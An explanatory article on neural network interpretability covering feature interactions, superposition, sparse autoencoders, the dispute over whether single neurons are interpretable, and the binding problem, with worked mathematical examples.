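# Feature interactions and compositional structure in neural network interpretability

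## What is a feature, and when do two features interact?

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between its input and its output. Researchers often break the network's internal state at some point into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or the last word naming a city. Two features interact when their joint effect on a later feature or on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects.

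*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) uses the stock example of "not good" and "not bad" in film reviews. Suppose a program scores reviews by adding up a fixed number of points for each word, and "good" gets more points than "bad". Then "not good" also gets more than "not bad", however many points "not" gets, so the program ranks the two phrases the wrong way round. A network that ranks them correctly must be doing something other than adding up fixed scores for individual words.

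### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is called the neuron's activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

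Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and writes back by adding to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

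Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position by itself, through a set of neurons. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an MLP layer reads the vector $h$ and adds

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

to the stream, where $W_1$ holds the neurons' input weights, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $W_2$ holds the output weights.

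Some neurons represent a single property. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers still disagree about whether this rules neurons out as units of explanation.

### Features as directions

The main alternative to the neuron is a direction in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as if a fixed offset separated male from female words. Directions also suit the residual stream better than single coordinates do. Rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so its coordinate axes are not special.

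The linear representation hypothesis turns this into a general claim. It holds that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that feature on the present input. Most accounts add that the sum is sparse: on any one input nearly all the $\alpha_i$ are zero. To read off a feature's strength one projects $h$ onto its direction, and to strengthen the feature one adds more of the direction.

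The word "linear" in the linear representation hypothesis causes a good deal of confusion. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), which popularized the hypothesis, states explicitly that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation vector is linear. The hypothesis therefore describes the format in which a network stores its intermediate results. It leaves open how the network computed them and what the next layer does with them, so two features can be combined in a linear sum and still interact when a later layer reads both.

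The original wording also conflated two ideas, as Chris Olah acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that each feature occupies a single dimension. The second is that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity acts as a scaling factor. Olah regards the second as the deeper property, and requiring only the second allows features to have several dimensions. Language models do seem to have some multidimensional features. For instance, they represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

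*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The survey counts the circular representation of the days of the week as a counterexample to the strong version, along with a recurrent network that stores token position in concentric shells. The weak version has plenty of support, from film-review sentiment to the latitude of cities, but Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis, since no single counterexample could refute it.

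Their best example is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes (simple readouts fitted to the activations) could tell black pieces from white only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 per cent. The same network therefore looks linear or nonlinear depending on which property researchers probe for. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset, which seems right. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

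Researchers also don't agree on what a feature is. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect how the model expresses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of the representation a feature and treat what the subspace means as a separate empirical question.

### Superposition, and the dictionaries that try to undo it

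A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because one feature at full strength looks like faint activity in each of the features that overlap with it.

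Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained the networks to compress, for example, 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A linear network always kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. Sparse features rarely interfere with each other, and the ReLU can filter out the little noise that remains. It is less certain that superposition causes the polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has no more features than neurons.

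If activations are sparse sums of overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover those directions by training a separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, usually several times longer than $h$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ as the sum of a dictionary of directions weighted by $z$. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the entries in $z$, so that only a few features are active at a time. A transcoder has almost the same design, but instead of rebuilding an activation vector, it models a layer's computation by predicting the output of the layer (in practice an MLP layer) from that layer's input.

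These dictionaries have been useful, and many of their entries are easy to label, but they aren't unique. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match.

### Measuring an interaction

Let $f$ be any number that one can measure downstream: the activation of a later feature, say, or the model's score for a particular next word. Run the network four times, with both features present, with only one, with only the other, and with neither. The pairwise interaction is

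$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

The first feature alone changes the output by f(first) − f(neither), the second alone by f(second) − f(neither), and the two together by f(both) − f(neither). The interaction is the joint change minus the two separate changes, which equals f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither). Equivalently, it is the effect of the first feature when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent.

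Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) use this difference for SAE features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, but the measure is much older than neural networks. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of treatments, is designed largely to estimate it. Tsang and colleagues trace such designs to the agricultural trials that John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran at Rothamsted in England in the nineteenth century. They credit the statistician Ronald Fisher with insisting in the 1920s that there was no other way to learn about interactions.

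Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ are each either absent (0) or present (1). Three invented functions of these features show the range of results. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one is present.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | | **0** | **1** | **−2** |

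ReLU(a + b) contains a nonlinear function, but on these four inputs the sum never goes below zero, so the ReLU never does anything and the two effects simply add. Subtracting 1 inside the ReLU changes that. Neither feature alone now gets the neuron above zero, and both together do: the neuron computes a logical AND, and its entire output is interaction. XOR is more extreme still. Each feature alone raises the output by 1, so addition predicts 2 for the pair, and the true value is 0. (One can build XOR from the other two columns, as ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), and the interactions combine in the same way: 0 − 2·1 = −2.)

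An interaction between two features also depends on which other features are present. In the neuron ReLU(a + b + c − 1), $a$ and $b$ interact with strength 1 when the third feature $c$ is absent, because the neuron is then the AND from the table. When $c$ is present, it cancels the −1, and $a$ and $b$ don't interact. Ma and colleagues average the four-term difference over many choices of which other features to keep. The average is a sensible summary, though positive and negative interactions can cancel in it. The dependence on $c$ is a third-order interaction. Under Tsang and colleagues' general test, a set of any number of variables interacts if $f$ can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the variables.

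Whether two features interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.1 with neither feature present, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 0.6 with both. On an additive scale, the interaction is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. On a multiplicative scale there is no interaction, because the first feature doubles the probability, the second triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. The same problem arises in medical statistics, where *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction separately for each scale. For language models, the usual choice is between probabilities and logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Researchers who choose differently can disagree about whether the same two features interact.

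### What an interaction is not

Features that often occur together in the data need not interact, because interaction depends on what the network does with them. "Salt" and "pepper" may often appear in the same sentences while each adds its own fixed amount to the output. Co-occurrence can even hide an interaction. If two features never appear apart, researchers can't measure the two middle terms of the formula on ordinary text and have to remove one feature artificially. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that co-occurrence and interaction differ in practice. It describes a modified SAE with extra decoder terms for products of features. The strength of those terms had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together, while the ordinary covariance between SAE features had a correlation of 0.82. These results cover only interactions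 in rebuilding an activation vector, not effects on the model's output.

Two features can have overlapping directions without interacting. Suppose the directions for $a$ and $b$ have unit length and overlap by 0.1. A linear readout along the direction for $a$ then gives a + 0.1b. The contamination from $b$ is additive, so the interaction is 1.1 − 1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0. If a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 follows the readout, the four values become 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0, and an interaction of 0.1 appears. So overlap can cause an interaction once something nonlinear acts on it. Features at exact right angles also interact strongly when a neuron like the AND in the table reads both, so interaction doesn't require overlap.

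Two features can both matter without interacting. In ReLU(a + b), each feature contributes 1 to the output, so removing either one halves it. Tsang and colleagues at one point loosely describe an interaction as a case where two variables are simultaneously important for a prediction, which blurs this distinction, but their formal definition is stricter.

### Where a transformer stops adding

Ma and colleagues prove that the interaction between features is exactly zero if everything downstream of them is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the tested states. Additions in the residual stream and all the weight matrices are affine, so interactions must come from a transformer's few non-affine operations.

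The most familiar source of feature interactions is the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. If two features feed the same neuron, its input can take four values, depending on whether neither feature, only the first, only the second, or both are present. The features interact at that neuron if the function is not linear over the range of those values.

Attention makes features interact through multiplication. An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in each attention layer) uses a score to set how much position $t$ takes from position $s$. The score is $x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s$, where $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the "query" and the "key". It is bilinear, meaning linear in each vector separately, so if both vectors are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of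 features. Each term multiplies the strength of one feature at $t$ by the strength of one feature at $s$. This product is a pure interaction because it is zero when either feature is absent.

The softmax then converts a position's scores into weights that add up to 1. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so a feature that raises the score of one position lowers the weights of all the others. The head multiplies the information it moves by these weights, which makes features that affect the weights interact with features in that information.

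Normalization is a less obvious source of interaction. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. If a vector consists of one feature of length 1, adding a second feature of equal length at a right angle increases the vector's length to about 1.41. Rescaling then reduces the first feature to about 71 per cent of its earlier strength. Any feature can weakly affect any other in this way. The effect is usually much smaller than in this example, because real vectors contain many features.

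Researchers often remove some of these sources on purpose. One approach that Barez and colleagues describe replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on a particular prompt. The resulting model is close to linear, so researchers can write each feature's activation as a sum of contributions from earlier features, apart from a threshold. Holding the attention patterns constant makes these sums easy to read, but it also means they can't explain why the model attended where it did.

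### Two literatures with one name

The phrase "feature interaction" is used in two bodies of work. In the older one, which grew out of statistics, a feature is an input variable, such as a word, an image patch, or a column in a table. Researchers keep or mask these variables and observe the output, which they can do without examining the network's internals. In the newer one, a feature is internal to the network, usually a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, and researchers add or remove it partway through the computation.

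The four-term formula applies to both, but a result for one is weak evidence about the other. In the "not good" example, the words interact strongly. An early layer might detect the combination and write a feature for "faint disapproval" into the residual stream. From that layer on, this feature might lower the review's score by a fixed amount, with no further interaction. Someone could then correctly find an important interaction between the words and simple addition among features in a late layer.

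### Three claims about interactions

The case for paying attention to interactions rests on three claims, and one could accept some of them without the others.

A combination of features can mean something that its parts do not. Koromilas and colleagues give the example of "Starbucks". Adding a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature gives the same result whether the text is about the company or merely mentions a star and some coffee. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) makes a similar point about structure. If you add a vector for a duck to a vector for a capybara, you can't tell from the sum which animal is sitting on the other. The dictionary can contain a separate Starbucks feature, and Koromilas and colleagues grant that this works well enough for reconstructing activations. They object that it hides how the network put the concept together, but this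 objection applies only if the network did build the concept from those parts.

A bolder claim is that a network's computation happens largely where features interact. A network of purely linear layers collapses into a single matrix, so a deep network can do more than one matrix only because of its nonlinear steps. But a nonlinear step needn't involve two features (a neuron can put a threshold on just one), and Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that linear functions make up the vast majority of the arithmetic. Whether most of the computation happens in interactions is therefore an empirical question, and answering it requires measuring how much of a network's behaviour can be explained by adding up the separate effects of its features.

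Wattenberg and Viégas say that an explanation which lists internal features without their interactions is incomplete, and Tsang and colleagues say the same of input variables. This is strictly true whenever any interaction differs from zero, but useful explanations always leave something out, so what matters is how much is omitted. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active SAE feature in many different contexts and recorded how the model's logits changed. If features simply added, the changes should all have pointed the same way, but they rarely did. That suggests the omission can be large, although the experiment compares a feature with its whole context and doesn't identify which other features were responsible.

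## Are single neurons the wrong unit of explanation?

Researchers must choose units before they can measure an interaction, and a different choice can create interactions or remove them. Neurons are the obvious candidates because the network computes with them and researchers don't need to train a second model to find them. But much of the field moved from neurons to learned features in the early 2020s. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, argued that the main evidence for the move had been misread.

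### Why researchers left neurons

In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues studied single neurons, and even single weights, in the image classifier InceptionV1. They traced a circle detector back to the curve detectors feeding it, and a dog-head detector back to detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. They called such a group of neurons and the connections between them a "circuit".

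The same essay contained an example suggesting that neurons are the wrong unit. InceptionV1 had a car detector, but in the next layer the car signal seemed to spread over a set of neurons that detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had too few neurons and so stored "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which a later neuron could recover it. If so, unrelated features can share a neuron, and studying that neuron by itself reveals little. Another well-known InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

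*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about what makes neurons fire, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. A comment on that post illustrates another explanation with a hypothetical neuron that tracks entropy. The neuron fires more when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. An observer who lacked the concept of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic, even though it tracks only one thing.

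Polysemantic neurons blocked the original circuits work, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which also found that SAEs could split some of them into cleaner features. Neurons in language models have also proved hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored neurons and SAE features from a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median SAE feature scored 12. That year, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

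### The car circuit, read again

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), withdraws the interpretation he helped make famous. He calls the piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis. His main argument about the car circuit is that if the network had stored the car in a pattern across dog neurons, some later neuron should read that pattern, and he says none does. He adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

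Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of Cammarata's essay in the Chinese technology press, reports his view that the "dog" neurons detect an object that faces the camera squarely and has matching left and right sides, such as a car seen from the front. Researchers had mistaken them for dog neurons because of feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image step by step until it excites a neuron as much as possible. InceptionV1's training data held far more dogs than cars, so the adjusted images tended to drift toward dogs. Cammarata similarly says that 4e:55 detects V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat, and that round things lower its activation.

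The argument about the missing reader is the stronger of the two, because it makes a definite claim about connections that anyone can check in a public model. The new labels are weaker evidence, because it is easier to find, after the fact, a shape that cats and cars share than to predict which objects will share a neuron.

Cammarata agrees with early researchers that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

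He also tried to force superposition by cutting one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch, according to Leiphone. The 10 neurons became broader, with one neuron for curves and loops replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a shortage of neurons made the network combine unrelated features, the 10 neurons should have each responded to a mix of unrelated things. The result is good evidence that networks can respond to a shortage by merging related features. But it may be an easy case, because superposition appeared in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues only when features were rare, and curves are common in photographs.

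### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and, during training, comes to detect related things, then things related to those. In a language model, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think the letters and the phrase were unrelated, but they are linked by "diy", which contains the letters and abbreviates the phrase.

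Recursive generalization and superposition predict different things about training. If a network packs features together only because they don't interfere, a neuron's new trigger can be unrelated to what it already detects. Under recursive generalization, the new trigger should be close to something the neuron already detects. Cammarata says this pattern holds in every case where he has watched neurons develop, including the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1.

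The hypothesis is weakest in its use of the word "neighbor". Leiphone illustrates it with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Almost any two concepts can be connected in enough steps, so the hypothesis needs a control that measures how often a researcher could build an equally plausible chain between two randomly chosen triggers.

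### Ninety per cent of what?

The most quoted numbers in the essay come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Counting by poles raises the number of successes, since a neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative counts as two.

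Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on which activations one counts and how one separates functions. Including more weak activations makes a neuron seem to have more functions. For example, one neuron activates strongly for text about the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one function or three is partly a matter of taste. Some apparent extra functions came from the tool, which used only the text before each activation and so did not show that the Titanic neuron often fires when "boat" is the next word. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that nearer 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples were small.

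Older estimates of how many neurons are interpretable are no more consistent. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes work on an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. A neuron passed the test if a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for what it responds to. Of the ordinary neurons, 35 per cent passed, compared with 60 per cent of neurons with the new function. The figure for ordinary neurons is about twenty times the 1.7 per cent from OpenAI's study. The two studies used different models and different tests, so a large part of the apparent rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent may reflect a change in what counts as interpretable.

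### Describing neurons by what they do

A more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10, with Cammarata as last author. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP layer into many groups of neurons ("experts") and routes each token to only a few of them.

One experiment tested how many neuron activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) by only 2.9 per cent. Neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd.

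Tigges and colleagues then asked what a neuron does, rather than which texts excite it. For a given firing, they traced which upstream neurons drove it and which downstream neurons used its output. This gives the neuron's subcircuit for that input. They worked out each subcircuit's function and clustered the subcircuits into groups they call modes. Two passages on different topics can therefore belong to one mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

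Clustering can produce tidy groups from almost anything, so results like these need a comparison. The study includes baselines that replace single neurons with random directions. If random directions had modes that were just as few and as clear, the tidy groups would come from the method or from the layer as a whole, and they would be no reason to treat neurons as the units of explanation. SAEs need the same kind of control, because the usual summary scores often can't distinguish what a network learned from artifacts.

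The last set of tests measured whether short descriptions written by AI agents predict how neurons behave. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that excite the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Another model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, these predictions repaired 73 per cent as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could. The agents could also write text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

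The simulation score is more informative than the detection score because random text is an easy contrast. A description that said only "sport" would do well for a neuron that fires on tennis. A neuron with a good score may also respond to more than one kind of text. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits and illustrates three neurons from the much smaller Gemma 3 270M. One responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its automated interpretability score was 0.93.

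### Replies from critics

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings are understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. All three were judging how much the findings matter, and none disputed the interpretation of a particular neuron.

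The most detailed test so far concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

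inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves something out. Tigges and colleagues had pruned only the experts that the router chooses and left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8 per cent of the chosen experts' neurons in the original measurement. A more efficient ranking brings the requirement down to 12 per cent. That is still sparse, but less strikingly so. inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90 per cent claim and has announced a labelling study to do it.

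Another objection is that how legible a neuron looks depends on the data used to study it. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models do in situations nobody has seen. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations, where it matters most.

Direct comparisons of neurons with SAE features conflict. In a pilot study, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random neurons from a vision model with 100 random SAE features, and an automated rater scored the features as substantially more interpretable. The scores were based on generated images, the kind of evidence that Cammarata thinks misled people about the dog neurons. He reports the opposite, that SAE features respond to a several times broader range of things than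 neurons do. SAE dictionaries for the same trained network also vary between training runs, while its neurons stay fixed.

Some support for neurons comes from outside Goodfire. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits that causally affect a model's output. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons write to the residual stream. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector each time it fires, so if that vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would always write both. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

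In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs misleadingly suggest that it is polysemantic, but its output is simply "John". Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

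### What legible neurons would mean for interactions

Even if the optimists are right and nearly every neuron has a short, accurate description, the network would still have to combine neurons. Under the old reading of the car circuit, a later neuron would sum over the dog neurons to recover a car feature stored in them. Under the new reading, "faces the camera" is a meaningful property that later neurons can combine with evidence of wheels or fur. Either way, a single neuron from that layer isn't enough to identify the car.

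The choice of units does change where interactions appear. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and two neurons have activations $p = a + b$ and $q = a - b$. Let a later quantity be

$$f = \frac{p^2 - q^2}{4} = ab.$$

In terms of the neurons, $f$ is one function of $p$ plus another function of $q$, so the neurons don't interact. But $f$ is 1 only when both features are present, so in terms of the features it consists entirely of their interaction. Two researchers could therefore correctly report opposite results about the same network.

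Every MLP layer's output is a sum with one contribution per neuron, so neurons in the same layer never interact in that output, even when the features they read do. Their contributions can interact later, when another layer applies a nonlinear step to the residual stream. A neuron-based account must therefore still explain how earlier neurons jointly make a later one fire. Tigges and colleagues build this into their definition of a mode, which depends on a neuron's connections to the rest of the network. The "John" neuron also needs such an account, because its output alone isn't enough for later layers to determine which John the text is about.

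Even if each neuron has one clear function, features may still overlap elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that the need for compression is much greater in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, even a neuron with one clear function reads from a stream in which features overlap, so one feature can weakly activate a neuron that serves another.

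Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. The number of possible combinations is very large. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on each token form about 41 billion pairs, compared with about 98 million in the smallest model. Most of those pairs may have no measurable interaction, but good descriptions of all 286,000 neurons wouldn't reveal which ones do. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

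## How can feature vectors represent which property belongs to which object?

Even a complete list of a network's active features, with a good label for each, can leave out their arrangement. Suppose a network represents a picture of a red square and a blue circle by adding up four feature vectors. A picture of a blue square and a red circle contains the same four features, and

$$(v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}) + (v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}) = (v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}) + (v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}).$$

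Both pictures get the same vector, so no later layer can distinguish them. Representing which property belongs to which object is called the binding problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a red apple and a green pear, and traces it to Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1961. The paper uses an older name for the failure, the "superposition catastrophe". A shortage of dimensions is not the cause, since the two sums would be equal even if the four vectors were orthogonal.

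One solution is to give every combination its own feature, such as "red square". With 50 colors and 200 shapes, this takes 10,000 features instead of 250, and the vectors for "red square" and "red circle" need not be related. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) doubt that language models work this way, because the models would need a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a grammatical position.

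### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and Smolensky's reply

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this difficulty into a general argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbol system explains why, since the two sentences have the same parts in different positions and the rules for combining parts apply to any name. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks lack such parts. One could wire a network to represent only one of the sentences, so the architecture doesn't explain why a network can handle both. They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but then the explanation would come from the symbol system.

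Paul Smolensky, another cognitive scientist, replied in 1990 with the tensor product representation, a way to build structures out of vectors. It describes a structure as a set of fillers (the elements) and roles (the positions they occupy). In "cats chase dogs", for example, "cats" fills the role of subject. To bind a filler vector $f$ to a role vector $r$, one multiplies every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$ and arranges the products in a matrix, $f r^\top$. The whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

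$$T = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top.$$

For the colored shapes, let the colors be fillers and the shapes be roles, with the invented vectors red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), square = (1, 1) and circle = (1, −1). A red square and a blue circle then give

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

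Swapping the colors gives a different matrix, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). Multiplying $T$ by (½, ½) reads out the color of the square, giving (1, 2), which is red. This works because (½, ½) has a dot product of 1 with the square vector and 0 with the circle vector, so the circle's contribution vanishes. Multiplying by (½, −½) gives (3, 1), the color of the circle. Such read-out vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Exact read-out therefore needs at least as many role dimensions as roles.

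Each pair's contribution to $T$ is a pure interaction between its filler and its role. The drawback is that the matrix is large. Vectors with 4,096 dimensions produce one with about 16.8 million entries. Holographic reduced representations, a scheme from the 1990s, compress the matrix to the original vector length by adding up groups of its entries, so that $c_k = \sum_i a_i b_{k-i}$, with the indices wrapping around. The compression adds noise. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, calculated that for long random vectors, reading a filler back out of a single compressed pair leaves an average squared error of half the filler's variance. They found a better scheme that reduces the error to a fifth, but it loses its advantage when the vector holds many pairs.

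Smolensky's construction shows that vectors can have constituent structure, but not that a network would learn such a structure in training. That second point mattered more for interpretability, and researchers had little evidence on it for decades.

### Matrices, tensors and references

The 2024 survey by Wattenberg and Viégas sorts most proposed binding mechanisms into three classes. In matrix binding, the network multiplies each vector by its own matrix before adding:

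$$r = Ax + By.$$

Suppose $r = Ax + By$, where $x$ is "red" plus "square" and $y$ is "blue" plus "circle". Exchanging the colors changes $r$ by $(A - B)(v_{\text{blue}} - v_{\text{red}})$, which is generally not zero. Each matrix acts as a slot for one object. When $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are nearly at right angles, so projecting $r$ onto $Av_i$ shows whether feature $i$ is in the first slot. Attention layers do something similar, since each head multiplies the information it moves by a matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Because $r$ is additive in $x$ and $y$, a network can record which object has which property without any interaction between the two objects.

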